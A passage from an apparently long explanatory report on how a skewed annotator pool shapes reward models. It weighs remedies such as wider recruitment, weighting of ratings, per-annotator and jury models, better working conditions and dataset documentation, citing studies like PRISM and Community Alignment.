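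It is also unclear what closeness to the ghost means in practice, because the measure compares patterns of departures from the model's predictions. A count of how often a person and the model gave a comment the same rating would be easier to interpret.

The study also cannot establish that pre-training is responsible, since all four models had already been through post-training. Testing the base versions too would show whether the gap existed before post-training. Lai and colleagues also argue that hiring more African annotators would not be enough, because young sub-Saharan men were the largest group in the dataset and still came last. But the researchers used that dataset, D3CODE, to test the models, not to train them, so the number of Africans in it had no effect on what the models had learned.

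### Why style might get through when opinions do not

The evidence that annotators' style reaches models is weak, and the evidence that offshore annotators' opinions reach them is weaker. If this difference is real, one possible reason is that pre-training matters more than ratings. A base model is trained on vastly more text than any group of annotators could write, and it may already be more likely to give certain answers.

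The training formula makes a simple version of this explanation unlikely. Suppose a base model is 100 times as likely to give answer A as answer B. With InstructGPT's penalty strength of 0.02, B would need a reward score only about 0.09 higher than A's to become equally likely at the theoretical limit of training. That difference would arise if annotators preferred B 52.3% of the time. Pre-training could still outweigh annotators' preferences if the developer stops well before this limit, or if the reward model wrongly predicts what annotators want on questions they never rated.

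The second possibility is quite realistic, because developers usually build reward models from pre-trained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to personal agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to community. The difference appeared even when both were trained on the same preference data. A reward model trained on few ratings on moral questions probably relies heavily on what it learned in pre-training.

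Guidelines could also explain the pattern. A developer may tell annotators how to handle hate speech or medical advice but let them choose between "it is" and "it's". A Nigerian annotator who prefers formal English would then pass that preference on to the reward model, but she would have to set aside some of her moral judgments to follow the guidelines.

Deference would have a similar effect, since an annotator who hides her moral views from a client is much less likely to hide a preference for one phrase over another. Deference could even strengthen annotators' influence on the model's style. Someone who fears losing her job might write example answers in the most formal English she knows, to show the client that she is educated. If so, the formality would reflect her job insecurity as well as her nationality.

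Another, simpler explanation is that the data may contain too few moral examples for the model to learn annotators' moral differences, even if pre-training, guidelines and deference had no effect. If only about 1% of prompts ask for a moral judgment, as in the InstructGPT data, then only about 100 of every 10,000 comparisons can teach the model the annotators' morals, while all 10,000 can teach it their taste in prose.

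To tell these explanations apart, a developer could hire annotators in Nairobi and Ohio, give both groups the same contested comparisons, and train a separate reward model on each group's ratings, starting from the same base model. The developer would also need a record of the annotators' private views. The developer could then compare the groups' private views, ratings and reward models, and the stage at which the difference between the groups disappears would indicate the cause.

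| Main cause | Private views | Official ratings | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Differ | Differ | Nearly the same |
| Guidelines | Differ | Differ only without the guidelines | Differ only without the guidelines |
| Deference | Differ | Differ only if annotators' jobs are safe | Differ only if annotators' jobs are safe |

A shortage of moral examples would produce the same pattern as pre-training, so the developer would need to repeat the experiment with many more contested comparisons to tell the two causes apart. If the two reward models then diverged, the original data had too few of them. To measure the effect of pre-training more directly, the developer could train reward models from several base models on the same ratings and check whether their scores on contested questions differed.

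A developer that has recorded where its annotators live could start with the ratings it already has. It could train one reward model on the Kenyan annotators' choices and another on the American annotators' choices, using the same prompts where possible, and then have both models score the two answers about taking a job abroad. If their scores differ more than those of two models trained on random halves of the American annotators, some of the difference between the groups remains despite the guidelines, the reviews and the annotators' own caution.

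## Choose a remedy for a skewed annotator pool

A developer whose annotators are nearly all young graduates can recruit different people, give more weight to annotators from underrepresented groups, keep the minority ratings that a majority vote would discard, or change the working conditions. None of these corrects every fault. For example, giving an annotator's ratings more weight doesn't help if the annotator is guessing what the client wants, because the guesses then count for more.

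### Recruit different people

If a group has no annotators in the pool, only recruitment can bring in its judgments. Two public datasets show how far recruitment can go when researchers prioritize it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) hired English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger project by Meta.

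| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Born in 75, living in 38 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Size | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons |
| Languages | Almost entirely English | 66% of comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi |
| Quotas sought | Age, sex and ethnicity in the US and UK; region and sex elsewhere | Age, sex, ethnicity and education in every country |
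| Pay per hour | £9 | $28 to $90 |

PRISM's participants talked to 21 chatbots about subjects they chose, including their values and controversies in their countries, and scored the answers. The chatbots' ranking depended on who scored them. One model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also gave very unstable rankings, and most regions can't have had many more participants than that.

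Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one chatbot for everybody. They drew 100 people from the American sample, found the chatbot this group rated highest, and checked how other people had rated it. When only men chose, the sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when a representative 100 chose. When only White people chose, average satisfaction rose but non-White participants were less satisfied, which a developer that looked only at the average would miss. The experiment tested choosing among finished chatbots, so it doesn't show that a wider pool would train a better one.

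Meta's experience shows that quotas are hard to meet. Its vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely to do the work. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Meta ran a second round aimed at under-represented groups, yet 74% of the Indian annotators in the final dataset were aged 18 to 34, 69% were men, and about 82% had completed post-secondary education.

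The researchers then gave up on balancing by education and selected 2,215 people balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. Two-thirds of the Indians in this subset were still under 35, and only 6% were 55 or older. This age mix counts as balanced because Meta's target was each country's users of generative AI, who are much younger than its adult population as a whole.

Both projects miss people who are offline, and neither set a quota for rural residents. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample skews White, Western and educated, and about nine in ten participants already knew something about language models. Community Alignment let people rate answers in their own language, but they had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English. Indian annotators worked in Hindi or English, so a Tamil speaker had to use a second language. To include a farmer with no internet connection,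 a developer would have to send an interviewer, as the World Values Survey does, to read two answers aloud and record which one the farmer prefers.

Wages need not be the main obstacle. PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, so their pay totalled about £16,000. It is harder to find people who haven't signed up to a website and to help them use the tools.

### Offer answers that differ

A wider pool of annotators achieves little if all the answers they can choose from reflect the same outlook. For example, if both answers to the woman with the job abroad tell her to decide for herself, an annotator in Manila cannot record the view that the chatbot should have given her parents' wishes more weight.

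Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is common. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries about answers to everyday requests, and opinions varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included at least one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included at least one that put economic and physical security first.

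Those figures rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. They then had GPT-4o play an annotator who always preferred the more traditional answer, and fine-tuned models on its choices. When the choices were among ordinary answers, the fine-tuned models were more traditional than the originals in 49 to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. With the varied answers, the figure was 70 to 83%. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so they show what training can pick up but not how people would see the answers.

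This remedy costs almost nothing, but it relies on one model to represent what a traditional answer sounds like, so a devout Filipino might find all four versions unconvincing.

### Weight the ratings

If a group is present but rare, a developer can count its ratings more heavily. The weight is the group's target share divided by its share of the pool. Suppose 90% of annotators are under 35 and the target is 50%. Each younger annotator gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. When training the reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the annotator's weight.

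If 70% of the younger annotators and 40% of the older ones choose answer A, the unweighted share for A is 67%. Weighting lowers it to 55% and narrows the gap between the two answers' scores from about 0.7 to 0.2.

The price is precision, because 100 people now supply half of the total weight. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would produce an equally precise result:

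effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

Here w is each person's weight. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778, or 360. The developer has paid 1,000 people but gets only the precision of a sample of 360, and the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 5. A balanced subset would be even less precise in this case, because it could keep only the 100 older annotators and 100 of the younger ones.

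The calculation assumes that every annotator makes the same number of judgments. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so a developer should base the weights on each group's share of the judgments.

Weighting cannot represent a group that has no members in the pool. If farmers are 5% of the target population and 0% of the annotators, their weight would be 0.05/0, which is undefined. The developer could put farmers in a broader category, such as people without degrees, but then the ratings of drivers and shop assistants would stand in for theirs.

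Weighting can also make the result worse when the annotators in a category differ from other people in it. Suppose that half of people under 35 would choose answer A, both in the population and among the annotators. Only 30% of older people would choose it, but the older annotators are unusual for their age in having taken up online work, and 70% of them choose it. Giving the older annotators more weight then moves the result further from the population's view.

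| | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Target population, half under 35 | 40% |
| Pool without weights | 52% |
| Pool with weights | 60% |

The weights correct the pool's age distribution exactly but move its answer further from the truth. A developer could detect this only by asking some older people outside the pool.

Weighting also helps only to the extent that the chosen trait is related to people's judgments. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* found that demographic traits did not help predict individual Americans' labels. If age groups also give the same labels on average for a question, a developer that weights by age would lose most of its precision and gain almost nothing.

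### Keep the disagreement

Recruitment and weighting may be wasted if a majority vote then discards what the new annotators said. One alternative is to train a model to predict each annotator's label separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that this matched or outperformed standard methods on seven subjective tasks. This approach also avoids contradictions between majority labels, which can arise when different people judge two similar sentences and a vote labels one as hate speech and the other as harmless.

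Modelling thousands of annotators separately takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces it by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group. This method performed better than both majority voting and separate models. Grouping people by agreement requires no demographic data, but an annotator whose view nobody shares will end up in a group that doesn't represent her.

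These models predict what different annotators would say, but the developer still has to decide whose answers to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit. Its system learns from individual ratings of social media comments and from the annotators' traits, such as race, gender and politics. The developer then describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The system picks annotators who fit that description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median of these averages.

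On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. When the system used only annotators' group membership, the error was 0.81. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, which is further evidence that people in the same category can differ widely.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool and reversed an average of about 14% of the standard model's decisions. The reversals were concentrated among comments that had divided the original annotators.

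If a jury chose between chatbot answers, the result could depend on how the developer allocated its seats. In an earlier example, 70% of annotators in Ohio and 25% in Nairobi preferred answer A to the question about the job abroad. A jury with six seats for each group would give A an average of 47.5% of its votes, so B would win. With eight seats for Ohio and four for Nairobi, A would get 55% and win, even though the annotators' preferences were the same.

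A developer also chooses whose judgments count when it sets weights or trains on whatever pool the vendor supplies. A jury's make-up is at least easy to publish, as Gordon and colleagues recommend, and outsiders can then object to it. They also warn that a developer could choose a prejudiced jury or blame the jury for the developer's own policy. The system needs sensitive personal details about annotators, which could leak. It also can't fill a jury seat if the pool has too few people with the required characteristics. Their test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men among more than 11,000 annotators.

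A predicted juror also reproduces any deference to the client in the ratings. If an annotator in Nairobi always gave the answer she thought the client wanted, the system will learn to predict that answer and present it as her own view.

### Change the work

To get sincere ratings from such an annotator, the developer has to make honesty safe, for example by guaranteeing her hours and pay and promising that nobody will reject her work because of an opinion. Community Alignment took some steps in this direction. Meta's vendor paid by the hour, and annotators were told to ignore what the company might value. The project's attention tests also didn't penalise opinions. In one test, a user asked for a school science essay, and only one of the answers was an essay, while the others included a recipe and a joke. Such a test can catch annotators who rush without teaching them which moral views the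 client prefers. However, the project had no comparison group working on ordinary terms, so nobody can tell how much these conditions changed the ratings.

Annotators also need a way to dispute the guidelines. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 94% of online workers in one survey had had work rejected or gone unpaid, and that unclear instructions are a frequent cause. A platform could let annotators mark a guideline as wrong or incomplete, keep their own rating, and still be paid. Someone with the authority to change the guideline would have to read these objections, which would cost money and delay delivery.

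A more ambitious change is to let annotators help write the categories, which clients usually choose. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) instead held workshops in which journalists and activists discussed and labelled news reports about violence against women, including killings. The project began in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

Participants couldn't take every local circumstance into account, so they had to limit how much context to consider and settled on what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for the purpose. Payment was also awkward, because the organisers wanted to recognise people's labour without turning a political collaboration into a purchase. Such workshops would be hard to use for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but a developer could use them to write guidelines for the few contested topics.

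There is little evidence that any of these changes alters ratings. Gao and colleagues analysed recordings, feedback surveys and brainstorming boards, which can show how people reached agreement but not how they would have labelled the same articles alone. The experiments on pay and money worries measured output and accuracy, mostly on tasks with right answers. Díaz and colleagues cite a project in Chicago in which local people labelled the tweets of gang-involved youths very differently from trained graduate students in social work. That project shows the value of local knowledge, but it compared different people rather than different working conditions. Better conditions are worthwhile for the workers' sake, but a developer that expects them to produce more honest ratings should test this.

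### Document the pool

CrowdWorkSheets is a list of 25 questions for developers to answer about a dataset made by online workers. The questions cover five stages:

- **The task:** which parts of it are subjective, what exact instructions annotators received, and what risks they faced.
- **The annotators:** whether the developer sought or excluded certain perspectives, what it knows about the pool's demographics, and whether the pool includes the communities that a resulting model may affect.
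- **The platform:** why the developer chose it, what it paid, and how annotators could communicate with the developer.
- **The analysis:** how the developer defined quality, whether it studied disagreement, and how individual answers became final labels.
- **The release:** whether the labels may go out of date, and whether annotators can withdraw their data.

The answers can reveal choices that would otherwise stay hidden. In a hypothetical example from Díaz and colleagues, the developer excludes anyone who doesn't label certain tweets toxic. Many people would approve, but the exclusion is a judgment about whose values should count, and readers can dispute it once it is written down.

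The questions don't cover how secure the annotators' jobs were, how often reviewers changed annotators' answers, or what share of the judgments each group supplied, so a developer should add these. Documentation takes little work if the developer keeps records from the start, but it doesn't correct a skew, and outsiders usually have to trust the developer's answers. Detailed tables can also identify people, since a pool of 40 may contain only one Zimbabwean.

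### Match the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Most useful remedy | Main cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group is missing | Recruit its members, in person if necessary | Time, translation and support | Recruits who differ from the rest of their group |
| A group is present but rare | Weight its ratings | Less precision | Groups with no members; unrepresentative members |
| The answers are too alike | Ask for answers that express different values | Very little | Outlooks the model portrays badly |
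| Annotators defer to the client | Secure contracts and a right to dispute guidelines | Higher pay and slower delivery | Respect for the client's knowledge |
| Annotators rush | Hourly pay, realistic targets and clear-cut attention tests | Fewer ratings for the same money | Sincere disagreement |
| A vote discards minority views | Keep individual ratings, or use a jury | More data on each person | The choice of whose view prevails |

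Some of these remedies work against each other. Writing guidelines together brings annotators towards agreement, but per-annotator models are useful only if annotators still disagree. A developer that wants to use both should collect each person's private ratings before they discuss the guidelines, because afterwards it can't tell what someone would have said alone.

Attention tests can remove some of the annotators recruited to correct the skew. Meta removed more than 350 annotators for failing quality or performance checks. If older people fail more often because the software confuses them, each round of checks makes the pool younger. The developer should record who fails and offer help before removing anyone.

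With a fixed budget, a developer also has to choose between paying annotators more and hiring more of them. In the earlier question about unpaid overtime, deference raised the share of Nairobi annotators choosing answer A from 50% to 68%. Doubling the pool from 1,000 to 2,000 would cut the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 2 but would not change the 18-point error from deference. If the developer instead doubled the pay of the original 1,000, and this lowered the strength of deference from 0.6 to 0.5, that error would fall to 15 points, a larger improvement than doubling the pool would bring. Nobody has measured whether doubling the pay would have that effect.
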